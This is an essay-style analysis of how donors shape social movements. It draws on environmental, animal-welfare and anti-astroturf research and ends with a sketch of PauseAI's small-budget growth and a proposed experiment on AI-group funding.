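Civil rights protesters in Birmingham could fund themselves partly because they already met in churches. Environmental and animal groups rarely have a similar institution to draw on, and some of those they campaign for, such as future generations and farmed animals, cannot contribute money, so they depend on sympathetic outsiders. Most American environmental foundations have funded professional organizations, while the Climate Emergency Fund, a nonprofit founded in 2019, has funded disruptive protest. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded professional campaigns that press food companies to treat farmed animals better. Because it is also the largest funder of AI safety, its record with animal groups is the closest precedent for how it treats a small movement that depends on it.

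### What environmental foundations pay for

In 2005 the sociologists Robert Brulle and J. Craig Jenkins published *Foundations and the Environmental Movement*, a study of which environmental groups receive grants. They sorted the groups by outlook. Some wanted to manage natural resources carefully, preserve wilderness, or tighten pollution laws. A smaller number fought the dumping of waste in poor and Black neighborhoods, or blamed environmental damage on the whole economic system. Brulle and Jenkins found that foundations gave mostly to professionally run organizations with conventional goals, and very little to environmental justice groups and radicals. Jenkins and Eckert had found much the same pattern in grants to the civil rights movement. Grant totals do not prove that foundations disliked radicals, since some radical groups never apply.

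Sarah Hansen, who directed the Environmental Grantmakers Association from 1998 to 2005, thought this preference had badly hurt the movement. Her report for the NCRP, *Cultivating the Grassroots* (Hansen 2012), urged funders to rely less on top-down strategies and give more to communities directly harmed by environmental damage. As Truthout's *Why the Environmental Movement Is Not Winning* summarizes her case, funders spent $10 billion between 2000 and 2009, yet the movement had won no significant change in federal policy since the 1980s. Hansen may be right about the cause, but a hostile Congress would also explain the lack of victories, and what local groups would have achieved with the same money is hard to know.

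Large donors also influence what a movement asks for. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* quotes Matthew Nisbet, a Northeastern University professor who studies money in climate politics, as saying that many big funders see themselves as strategists as well as grant makers.

The sociologist Tim Bartley described one strategy foundations have used in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), a history of forest certification. In the 1980s, rainforest activists had urged people to boycott tropical timber. Some environmentalists worried that a boycott would make standing forest less valuable, encouraging owners to clear it for farming. The alternative was certification, in which inspectors check how a company manages its forest and wood from well-managed forests carries a label. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, runs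 the best-known scheme.

Certifying wood achieves little if stores don't want certified wood. Bartley found that a group of American foundations, which coordinated their grants in the 1990s, supported both the certification scheme and activists who picketed and shamed retailers for selling wood from old-growth forests. A retailer could end the protests by promising to favor certified wood, as Home Depot did in 1999 after a campaign led by the Rainforest Action Network.

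The activists got the money without giving up their tactics. They still hung banners and picketed stores, but they now demanded something a retailer could agree to buy. Bartley concluded that foundations can steer a movement by building a project that includes many different groups, without making any of them more moderate. This influence is harder to notice than a donor rewriting a grantee's plan. A retailer that met protesters outside its stores and certifiers in its offices might not have known that some of the same foundations funded both.

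### The Climate Emergency Fund

The founders of the Climate Emergency Fund thought the climate movement had enough policy experts but too little unrest. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, filmmaker Rory Kennedy and entrepreneur Trevor Neilson began discussing the fund after a California wildfire in 2018. They took the idea to Aileen Getty, an heir to the Getty oil fortune, who committed the first $600,000. Sarah Ezzy, vice president of Getty's foundation, was the fourth founder. In 2022, film director Adam McKay pledged another $4 million.

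Climate Emergency Fund has no endowment, so it has to raise whatever it gives away. Its *Case Statement* (2026) reports 5,800 donors and $22.5 million in grants to 156 organizations since 2019. Annual grants peaked at about $5 million in 2022 and came to $4.1 million in 2025. These sums are small for climate philanthropy, but they cover 50 to 95 percent of many grantees' yearly operating costs. Most of the money pays organizers' wages. A new group usually gets enough for two or three full-time activists, who coordinate a much larger number of volunteers.

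At first the fund supported many kinds of activism, including groups of mothers worried about their children's future. Early in 2022 it restricted itself to groups that use disruptive tactics or directly support them. Its staff also began to grade grantees, based partly on how many people joined and how much press coverage they got. By the fund's own count, its disruptive grantees had a median of 3.04 media mentions for every $1,000, compared with 0.11 for the others.

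Funding that rewards disruption is philanthropic channeling in the opposite direction from the one sociologists usually describe. A group that needs the money has a reason to plan something disruptive, or to continue blockades it has grown tired of. Counting press mentions also gives an article that mocks the protesters the same weight as one that explains their demand.

The fund, a 501(c)(3), also restricts its grants to legal activities such as training, recruitment and wages. This rule protects donors, whom the fund describes as "fully insulated from legal risk," but it probably does little to restrain the activists. An organizer paid by the fund can recruit volunteers who later get arrested, and a group that uses its grant for rent can spend its other income on blockades.

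Climate Emergency Fund publicizes its grants but also accepts anonymous donations. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a 5,000 percent increase in the number of anonymous donations in a single year and attributes it to a political climate more hostile to activism. The public can therefore learn which groups the fund supports but may not learn who paid for the grants. Donors may have good reasons to fear exposure, but anonymous donations make the fund more vulnerable to accusations about hidden backers.

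### The oil heir and the soup

In October 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group that the fund had helped to start, threw soup at the glass covering Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London. Some critics soon called it hypocritical for Getty, an oil heir, to pay people to disrupt British commuters and museum visitors. A rumor also spread online, partly among people who wanted action on climate change, that the oil industry was secretly funding irritating stunts to discredit the whole movement.

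Getty replied in the *Guardian* within days. She applauded the protest, acknowledged funding climate activism, and pointed out that her family had sold its oil company decades earlier. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, cites the article in its profile *Climate Emergency Fund*.

The rumor is weak even without Getty's word, because it requires a hidden sponsor who wants the protests to fail, and Getty had publicly backed the fund since 2019. Ezzy told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the fund did not know about the soup protest in advance. She thought the fund's lack of a "collaborative design process" with its grantees kept it at a distance from their protests but made the results inconsistent.

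Getty and Ezzy left the board in 2023. Getty had wanted to get people of all kinds into the streets, and said that the fund's later focus on certain kinds of activism "just didn't align with my values." So the fund's strategy became narrower than she wanted, and she had less influence over it than critics supposed when they imagined her directing the protests. Calling Getty a hypocrite is a judgment about her character and doesn't show who chose Just Stop Oil's demand.

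The fund's grantees still depended on it after Getty left. According to the same profile, the fund provided roughly 90 percent of Just Stop Oil's income in the first year and 50 percent in the second. The fund says it gave the group "over $1 million in seed funding," but the group spent about $6.3 million by July 2024. The percentages are hard to reconcile with these amounts unless the fund made large later grants that it did not count as seed money. In either case, Just Stop Oil would have had trouble starting without a foreign donor, though it later found other supporters.

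### What became of Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil launched in April 2022 to demand that the British government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its members first blocked oil terminals, then disrupted roads, sporting events and museums. Police arrested more than 3,000 of them over two years. The Labour Party, then in opposition, confirmed in 2023 that it would stop issuing new North Sea licenses, and it kept to the policy after winning the July 2024 election. In March 2025 the group announced that its demand had been met and that it would end its disruptive protests.

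Climate Emergency Fund presents this as one of its greatest successes. It assumes that Just Stop Oil deserves 10 percent of the credit for Labour's decision, and calculates that each dollar spent on the group kept 27.3 metric tons of carbon dioxide in the ground. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10 percent is a guess. The fund also assumes that other countries won't pump more oil to replace what is left under the North Sea.

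Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examined newspaper coverage and opinion polls from Just Stop Oil's three years of activity. The group got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but much of it was about crime and public disorder, and only about 14 percent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licenses. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles about the group. Of the 250 people the researchers surveyed in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many thought, understandably given its name, that it wanted to end all use of oil at once.

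Coverage of licensing rose and fell with coverage of Just Stop Oil, so the protests may have helped put the issue on the agenda. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licenses than opposed it. By July more people opposed it, but the earlier balance had returned by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because the shift occurred among Conservative voters and most people did not know what Just Stop Oil wanted. They think it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

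Just Stop Oil itself remained unpopular, with only 16 percent of the public viewing it favorably. The government cited its protests to justify new restrictions on protest, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. In a 2023 survey, only 29 percent of respondents thought prison appropriate for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 survey a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists.

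Other groups in the fund's wing of the movement have also changed. Extinction Rebellion in Britain had already moved away from disruption, and Germany's Last Generation decided to rename itself New Generation, according to Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*. Climate Defiance, an American group that got most of its first-year money from the fund, was still confronting politicians in 2025. The fund's annual report shows that it raised $4.7 million and spent $5.2 million in 2025, and that its assets fell from $2.6 million to $1.4 million. In 2026 it plans to support campaigns against data centers that run on fossil fuels, and it expects those campaigns to produce the next mass climate movement.

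### Do unpopular protesters help their moderate allies?

Donors can argue for funding disruptive activism even if the public dislikes the activists. Haines inferred from civil rights groups' financial accounts that radicals brought money to moderates, but his evidence could not rule out other causes. Researchers have since tried to isolate the radical flank effect with experiments.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers gave the first group either a moderate or a radical goal and either peaceful or extreme tactics. The second group was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. If people liked the second group more after reading about an extreme first group, the contrast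 must have caused the difference.

The first experiment concerned animal rights. In the extreme version, activists blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. This reduced support for these activists from 3.94 to 2.99 but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and people's willingness to act on its behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

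Radical goals had almost no effect on support for the moderates, but radical tactics made the moderates seem less extreme, and people then identified with them more. The gain in the climate experiment was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have exaggerated it, because participants read about one group directly after the other. Newspaper readers may hear about the moderates weeks later and remember only that they found climate activists annoying.

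The moderates in these experiments also had no visible connection to the radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are closely aligned. Opponents could cite a shared donor as evidence of this. British Conservatives called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil," and could point to Dale Vince, a green-energy entrepreneur who had given money to both.

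Social Change Lab, a British research organization, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. It learned in advance that Just Stop Oil would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, in the week of November 7, 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again just afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it tended to increase more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased the most. *Nature Sustainability* published the study in 2024 as "Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations" (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues).

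The UN climate conference COP27 opened the day before the blockades and was in the news throughout, so it could also have raised support for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that support for climate policies rose over the two weeks but was not linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil, whereas support for Friends of the Earth was. This weakens the objection, but people who followed climate news more closely that fortnight could have learned more about both groups. The study's estimates also imply that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of the average rise in support for Friends of the Earth. The rest probably came from the conference.

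Awareness of Just Stop Oil did not increase support for climate policy in this survey, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. There were signs of polarization, with skeptics becoming a little less supportive and sympathizers a little more. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* describes an earlier poll, which surveyed about 2,000 people three times around the April 2022 protests and found no loss of support. The researchers suggest that those protests caused less resentment because they targeted oil depots more than drivers.

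The Climate Emergency Fund pays Social Change Lab and cites its research to potential donors. The lab registered its analysis plan beforehand and reported the disappointing results on climate policy along with the encouraging ones, so there is little reason to think the money changed its findings. Still, a donor committed to disruptive protest will tend to fund research on whether it works and publicize the results it likes.

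Other studies are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many as in Simpson and colleagues' study. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for measures such as a carbon tax. A more moderate group gained no support, which is strong evidence against the assumption that moderates always benefit from extreme protest.

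*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. Radicals raised support for moderates in a British dispute over sustainable catering at a university, but in an American dispute over fracking their only effect was to lower support for themselves. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruption alienated people from the activists but not from the wider climate movement.

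In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments in Germany. They tested whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, improved attitudes towards the school-strike movement Fridays for Future more than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did. Over thirty days it did in news articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but comments on right-leaning outlets became more hostile. The benefit did not last, and over longer periods commenters on the left became less favorable than the comparison predicted.

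A donor could reasonably conclude that disruptive protest attracts attention, makes the protesters disliked, and seldom does much damage to the cause, although the French results are a serious exception. The benefit to moderates is small and unreliable, so it seems a poor reason on its own to fund a radical group. The fund's better argument is that Just Stop Oil got newspapers to write about oil licenses.

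### Open Philanthropy and farmed animals

For farmed animals, Open Philanthropy looked for a tactic with a record of success and then paid for much more of it. Lewis Bollard joined in 2015 to lead the program, and its first large grants, in 2016, supported campaigns to get egg-laying hens out of cages. At the time, most American hens lived in cages that gave each bird less floor space than a sheet of letter paper.

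In a corporate campaign, activists ask a food company to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date. If the company refuses, they use undercover footage, advertisements and protests to embarrass it until it would rather make the promise than face more bad publicity. Then they approach its competitors and point out that a rival has already agreed. The method uses confrontation to win a moderate demand, much as the campaign against Home Depot did.

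Before Open Philanthropy made its grants, animal groups had run corporate campaigns for years, and McDonald's had promised in September 2015 to phase out eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada. Open Philanthropy chose the tactic when it seemed to be working, rather than forcing it on the movement, and greatly increased the number of people paid to run such campaigns.

The program made more than 160 grants worth almost $100 million in under four years, Bollard said in a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned in Farm Animal Welfare*. By May 2024 it had made more than 400, ranging from $15,000 for training two veterinary researchers to a three-year commitment of $13 million (Tremlett and Bollard, *AMA*, 2024). Much of the European work used the same model. Open Philanthropy's *Animal Equality — EU Farm Animal Welfare* describes $2.1 million in 2017 for investigations and corporate campaigns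 in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

Open Philanthropy became the farmed-animal movement's leading donor for corporate campaigns and one of its largest donors overall. Its money reaches more groups than it funds directly, because some recipients pass the money on. A grant record copied by Longterm Wiki shows $10 million for The Humane League, an American group that supplies grants and guidance to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of more than 80 organizations in 67 countries. A small group in the alliance can therefore depend on Open Philanthropy without having applied to it. *Past Funding to Africa* finds that African farmed-animal funding is strongly and increasingly concentrated among a few major donors linked to effective altruism, including The Humane League's program with Open Philanthropy.

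According to the US Department of Agriculture, about one in ten American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016, and about four in ten did by 2024. State laws against cages caused part of the increase, and campaigners had worked for some of those laws too. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) credits corporate campaigns with improving conditions for hundreds of millions of animals. The case study introduces a history that Coefficient Giving commissioned from Shane Hamilton of the University of York.

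In the best-known estimate of cost-effectiveness, Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities calculated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many companies will keep their promises, or how many would have changed without the campaigns. An affected year is also not necessarily a good one, since a cage-free hen can still live in a crowded barn.

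Here too the funder paid for some of the research on its own strategy. Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $200,000 over two years for research that included the effectiveness of corporate campaigns. Cage counts are harder to dispute because they come from government statistics. Bollard was fairly cautious about the overall record when Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* reviewed the program. He praised the corporate and legislative progress but noted the absence of a national law and the meat industry's power, and said that "the jury is still out."

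### The critics' case and the reply

Abolitionists, who want people to stop using animals, object to the campaigns' goal. They argue that cage-free labels reassure shoppers that eating eggs is acceptable, and that an organization negotiating with egg buyers will stop telling the public not to eat eggs. Every large grant for welfare reform makes the reformers more prominent and leaves abolitionists with a smaller share of the movement's attention and staff.

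In *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays critical of effective altruism, grassroots activists argue that effective altruist donors prefer work with results they can count. A campaigner can report how many hens a pledge covers, but someone who runs an animal sanctuary or teaches vegan cooking in a poor neighborhood has no comparable number. Other critics object that a small and not very diverse group of wealthy people and researchers decides which projects deserve money, and that this group favors corporate and technological solutions too much.

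"Starved" may be too strong a word for what happened to these groups. Open Philanthropy brought new money into a field that had little, and a grant to The Humane League did not necessarily take money from a sanctuary. The critics' evidence is largely testimony, which does not show whether abolitionist groups' incomes fell after 2016 or grew more slowly than those of other groups. A volunteer group can still lose people when a professional organization nearby starts offering salaries.

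Bollard's defense rests on results. In the 2019 talk, Bollard called recent successes and failures one of the most powerful kinds of evidence in a field with little evidence of any kind. Open Philanthropy's animal team has also acknowledged that only a few approaches have a record of greatly reducing suffering, and it funds groups trying new ones, including the Shrimp Welfare Project. This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to improve the lives of as many animals as possible soon. It does not address the concern of abolitionists, who expect a movement built around better farm conditions to have trouble later calling for an end to animal farming. Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment gives even a donor who cares only about reform some reason to want radicals around, though not necessarily to fund them.

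The team has accepted one of the criticisms, listing over-reliance on a single big funder among the field's problems. It has tried to recruit other donors. Longterm Wiki's *Focus Philanthropy — Farm Animal Welfare Fundraising* records a $440,000 grant in 2024 to an organization that introduces philanthropists to farmed-animal groups. Open Philanthropy also belongs to Farmed Animal Funders (FAF), a donors' network. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated in an interview with the network, FAF's *Open Philanthropy*, that perhaps half of the members were not yet funding the field in 2017.

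Having more donors gives a group some protection only if they are willing to fund the same work. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It had recently supported much of Rethink Priorities' work, including studies of shrimp and insect welfare. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, committed to sustaining the insect research through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other invertebrate and wild-animal projects lacked secure funding.

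## Experiments on how people react to learning who pays

A group that relies on one donor can lose its income when the donor's priorities change, and it may lose public trust when people find out who the donor is. Case studies are a poor way to measure that loss of trust because other causes are hard to rule out. Wal-Mart's group collapsed after reporters exposed it, but unions were attacking the company at the same time. Just Stop Oil was unpopular for reasons that had little to do with Aileen Getty. Experiments can isolate the effect of learning who pays by giving people the same description of a group with or without the facts about its funding and comparing their reactions.

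Only a few such experiments exist, and most concern companies that pose as citizens or foreign governments that meddle in protests. They also measure different effects of learning about a hidden sponsor. People may think worse of the sponsor and its group, stop believing the group's message, or grow suspicious of every group that campaigns on the issue, including honest ones.

### Front groups before and after exposure

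Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 students at three Midwestern universities for four weeks. The study used three real organizations whose names suggested the opposite of what they lobbied for. The National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, backed by the drug company Merck, opposed federal control of prescription prices. Keep America Beautiful, which Pepsi-Cola supported, opposed laws against litter and preferred voluntary cleanups. Each student dealt with only one organization and initially favored the regulation it opposed.

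In the first week the students rated the organization and its sponsor. In the third they read a press release that made the organization's case in its own words. In the fourth they read a news story that named the sponsor and explained what the organization really wanted. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
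|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the regulation | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

The press release moved students who disagreed with it toward its position and improved their view of the front group. When they learned who had paid for it, the group's credibility fell by almost a full point, to 0.6 below where it started. The sponsor, which had not gained significantly from the campaign, ended about half a point down. On the issue itself, students only returned to roughly the opinion they had held before the campaign, and did not become more supportive of regulation out of annoyance.

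But students learned from the news story both who was paying and that the group's name misrepresented its aims. Someone who discovers that a "wetlands coalition" wants to build on wetlands has good reason to distrust it, even if its members pay for everything. Every student read both texts, so there is no comparison group that didn't read the news story. Repeated questioning probably doesn't explain drops this large, but Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that students in an experiment read more attentively than people usually do.

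### Warnings, disclosure and the message

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether warning people beforehand could protect them. In the second week, 116 of the students read a general warning about groups that mislead the public, attributed to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group the researchers had made up. The other 88 read a column about swearing in politics. After the press release, support for regulation was 5.45 among the students who had read the warning and 5.13 among the rest. About a third of that gap existed at the start, though the researchers adjusted for this in their analysis. The warning made no difference to how students rated the front groups.

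Pfau and colleagues tested warnings from a third party, but they had no version in which the front group admitted its sponsorship in the press release. Their results therefore don't show whether a group does better to publish its donors or to wait for a reporter to find them.

DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) describes an experiment, published that year, in which Charles Cho and colleagues built fake astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and tested how more than 200 undergraduates responded to them. The sites differed in their scientific claims and in what they disclosed about their funding. Students who used the astroturf sites came away less certain about the causes of global warming than students who used the grassroots sites. Because the scientific claims differed as well as the disclosures, this is better evidence that manufactured doubt works than that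 people punish its funders.

### When an accusation is enough

Opponents who call protesters paid often have little proof. *Muddying the Waters* (Chow and Levin 2024) is the nearest test of such a charge. It surveyed 2,563 American adults in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadian adults in the spring of 2021. Participants read about an imaginary protest in 2025, in which some 5,000 people tried to stop an oil pipeline from passing too close to a community's water supply. About a third then read that no foreign country had interfered. The others read that their own country's intelligence agencies were either 75 or 100 percent certain that Saudi Arabia, Norway or Russia had given the protesters money or training. The supposed aim was to sabotage local oil and gas production to benefit the foreign country's companies.

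The share of people who strongly agreed that the government should give in to the protesters fell by about 5 percentage points in the United States and 4 in Canada. The share who strongly agreed that the police should arrest them rose by 6.8 points in the United States and 8.4 in Canada. Average support for concessions fell by roughly 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The effect is modest, but participants had read only a few sentences about a fictional protest.

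Chow and Levin expected money to do more harm than training, because people tend to assume that whoever pays is in charge, and they expected aid to do less harm if it arrived after the protests had begun. Neither the type of aid nor its timing made a detectable difference. Aid that came several weeks after the first protests reduced support about as much as aid that came six months before them. So if activists answer the astroturf charge by pointing out that they were protesting before any donor noticed them, their defense is sound, but it may not persuade many people who hear the charge.

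Reactions were also similar regardless of which country was accused and whether the intelligence agencies were fairly sure or certain. In the American survey, it made no clear difference whether an environmental group or a Black civil rights group led the protest.

Chow and Levin estimate that doubts about the protesters' sincerity account for 18 percent of the lost support for concessions among Americans and 15 percent among Canadians. One Canadian participant dismissed the protest as a "make work project financed by the Saudi government," and others wrote about treason. Worry about energy supplies explained another part of the American reaction but none of the Canadian one. These percentages are rough because the researchers randomized the accusation, not the doubts that followed from it. Most of the effect remains unexplained.

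People who cared most about the environment were among the most critical of the accused protesters. Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests that committed environmentalists may react strongly against protesters whose motives seem uncertain. Chow and Levin did not plan this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, an accusation could hurt a group most among the people the group wants to recruit.

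The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary accusation. Its accusation came from intelligence agencies, which are more believable on this subject than a company's spokesperson. The comparison group also read an explicit statement that nobody had interfered, which people don't get about most real protests. And the fictional sponsors wanted something that the protesters did not, much as in the rumor that oil companies were secretly paying for attacks on paintings.

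### Suspicion of honest groups

Astroturfing could do wider harm if people who learn about fake groups come to distrust real ones. Lock and Seele offer some weak evidence of this in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (2017). In a real Swiss case, an agency recruited students to oppose a referendum on executive pay by posting online comments under false names. Lock and Seele moved the story to an invented country and gave it to business students at a German university. Other students read a version in which a pro-business student association worked with the business lobby to argue the same side.

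Lock and Seele kept 82 responses after removing unreliable ones. Trust in the astroturfing organization averaged 2.82 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for the organization in the grassroots version, a large gap of about four-fifths of a standard deviation. Ratings of authenticity were 3.30 and 3.74, a difference that was just short of statistically significant.

The honest campaign still scored below the middle of the scale. Lock and Seele suggest that the spread of astroturfing may have led people to distrust genuine citizens' groups too. They also found that students who thought astroturfing was common had less trust in the organization they read about. But a cynical student will probably both think manipulation is common and distrust any lobby, without one belief causing the other. And the students who rated the honest campaign had not read about the fake one. To measure whether distrust spreads,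 researchers would have to tell people that one group is fake and then ask about another, just as the radical flank experiments describe a radical group and then ask about a moderate one.

In the honest version, willing participants had the support of a rich ally. Readers trusted this campaign more than they trusted the hired commenters, but still not very much. Some may have disliked the cause, since the campaign was defending large payments to executives.

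### What makes a protest persuasive

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters 2019) added diversity to the list and tested it by showing people altered television news items. Belgians saw a demonstration about asylum seekers, and Americans a Black Lives Matter demonstration about police brutality. In both countries viewers were more supportive when the protesters came from varied backgrounds, behaved well and acted in unison. In the American experiment, this was partly because viewers identified more with the protesters. Viewers' existing opinions also strongly influenced how they felt about the protesters.

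Politicians seem to look for slightly different things in a protest. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed similar news items to elected Belgian representatives. The crowd's size and unity persuaded them most, changing how important they considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do. Wouters and Walgrave interpret a protest as a signal to politicians about what part of the public wants.

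Neither experiment mentioned money, but both help explain what an astroturf accusation might damage. If a sponsor has paid for the buses or the participants, a large crowd no longer proves that many voters care. The accusation could therefore do more harm with legislators than with the public, whom crowd size did not consistently influence. AI protest groups draw small crowds, so they have less of this evidence to lose. They might gain more from showing that their few dozen members come from different backgrounds and agree on what they want.

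### What an experiment on an AI group would need

None of these experiments tests how people react to sincere activists whose rich donor shares their goal. Exxon-Mobil did not share the apparent aims of the wetlands coalition, and the fictional Saudi agents did not care about local drinking water, so people who learned about the sponsor also learned about a conflicting motive. The results apply best to campaigns with a company behind them, such as the child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded. If a donor sincerely wants AI regulated, people have less reason to revise their view of a group that asks for regulation, so the loss of trust should be smaller. This is a guess, and it assumes that people believe the donor is sincere.

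People can also object to a donor whose identity is public. *The ethics of accepting tainted donations* (2023) describes research by Rahwan and Leuker on whether institutions should take money from people with bad reputations, such as Jeffrey Epstein, who gave to MIT after his conviction for sex offenses. Rahwan and Leuker found that keeping such a gift anonymous made it only slightly more acceptable, and that the public held universities and museums to a stricter standard than charities that provide human services. Disclosing a donor may therefore do little for an AI group if people object to the donor personally.

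A useful experiment would describe the same AI group, with the same demand for a law on safety testing, to randomly selected adults. Only the account of its money would vary:

- Members pay for the group with small donations.
- The group's own website says that a technology billionaire provides most of its budget.
- A reporter discovers the billionaire's gifts, which the group had never mentioned.
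- A reporter discovers the gifts after the group had denied having any large donor.
- An AI company calls the group astroturf and offers no evidence.

Half of the readers told about the billionaire would also learn that members vote on the group's demands, and the other half would learn that the billionaire approves the demands. All readers would then rate the group, the proposed law, and a second AI group that has no large donor. Those told about the billionaire would also rate him. The researchers should ask for the ratings again a month later, because a bad first impression may fade.

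If people trust the group just as little when it discloses the billionaire's funding itself as when a reporter reveals it, they object to the money rather than the secrecy. If the members' vote restores most of the trust, people mainly care about who decides. A drop in support for the law would mean that the donor hurts the policy as well as the group. A drop in trust in the second group would be the first good evidence of spillover.

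Chow and Levin set a minimum of about 800 people per comparison, so testing the five versions would require around 4,000 people, and testing the effect of the members' vote would require more. Online surveys of that size are common. Repeating the experiment with legislators or their staff would be harder but worthwhile, because they are the people an AI group most needs to convince that its supporters are real.

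## PauseAI: protest on a small budget

PauseAI relies on volunteers, as Just Stop Oil did, but forbids them to break the law. It spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries in its first three years, under a tenth of what Just Stop Oil spent in little more than two years. If large gifts make movements less independent, PauseAI should be one of the most independent groups in AI safety. It has also stayed small, and in 2026 its leaders told potential donors that it would run out of money in October.

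### From a chat server to a federation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. Joep Meindertsma took up the idea and in May founded PauseAI, which began as little more than a server on the chat platform Discord. A handful of people came to its first protest. Volunteers in other countries then started groups, often alone, by handing out flyers and writing to politicians. According to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group's 2026 appeal for funding, luck mattered a lot at this stage. Some groups folded because their one active volunteer got busy or moved away.

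About two years after its founding, PauseAI announced a grant from FLI and advertised four paid jobs. By then it had 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It also raises money through donations, merchandise and applications for other grants, and does not pay its board. Its roadmap lists more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' own projects. PauseAI also reports an advertising grant from Google worth $10,000 a month, even though it marches on Google's AI offices.

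The $600,000 doesn't include most of the labor. Maxime Fournes, now the chief executive, worked for PauseAI full-time for two years without pay. A software developer who commented on the appeal had quit a job to do the same. Unpaid full-time work keeps a group's costs very low, but few people can afford to do it.

In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest to date. That month PauseAI also held a conference at the European Parliament, and eight members of the Parliament attended. Twelve national groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the chapters delivered most of the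 visible work of early 2026 and had largely planned it before the new paid leadership took over, so it is better evidence of what the volunteers can do than of what the professional organization adds.

PauseAI's current leadership dates from December 2025. Until then, a team of around twenty people set its direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid executive team now runs PauseAI and answers to a board that includes Meindertsma, while senior volunteers give their views through an advisory council. PauseAI has professionalized in the way Staggenborg described in abortion-rights groups, though it did so while it still had little money.

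The national chapters form a federation. They decide most of their own work, but each adopts a common mission, a set of public positions and a code of conduct. A chapter may add to these but not contradict them. Chapters use PauseAI's name under a license that the central team can revoke, and they are supposed to raise their own money. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year to run. It had relied on the central organization for all its funding, and learned that this support would stop at the end of June 2026.

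### The neighbors

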